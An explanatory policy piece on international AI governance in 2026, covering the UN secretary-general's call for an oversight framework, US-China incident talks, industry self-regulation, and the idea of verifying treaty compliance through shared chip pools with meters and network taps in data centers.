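Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, up from three in 2017. That month, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

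At a summit in Barbados on November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to share more information about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that have few.

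Shared pools of AI chips could give more countries a reason to accept verification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members help with peaceful nuclear energy, and those without nuclear weapons accept inspections. A similar bargain for AI could give countries access to chips in data centers built with meters and network taps. Without such a bargain, many governments might see limits on chips as a way for the United States and China to keep their lead.

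The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, took a smaller step in September, when they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments, which scheduled the next exchange for November at the latest. The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but it would not let either government check what the other was training.

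In Washington in September, AI executives signed an agreement with President Trump that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Some executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

Political will is lacking partly because compliance is hard to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether states are able to check compliance. A government that expects its rivals to cheat has little reason to negotiate, and engineers have little reason to build expensive equipment for a treaty that nobody is negotiating. Companies and governments could break this cycle by first testing taps and meters in a few of their own data centers, where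 a failure would not put anyone at a strategic disadvantage.
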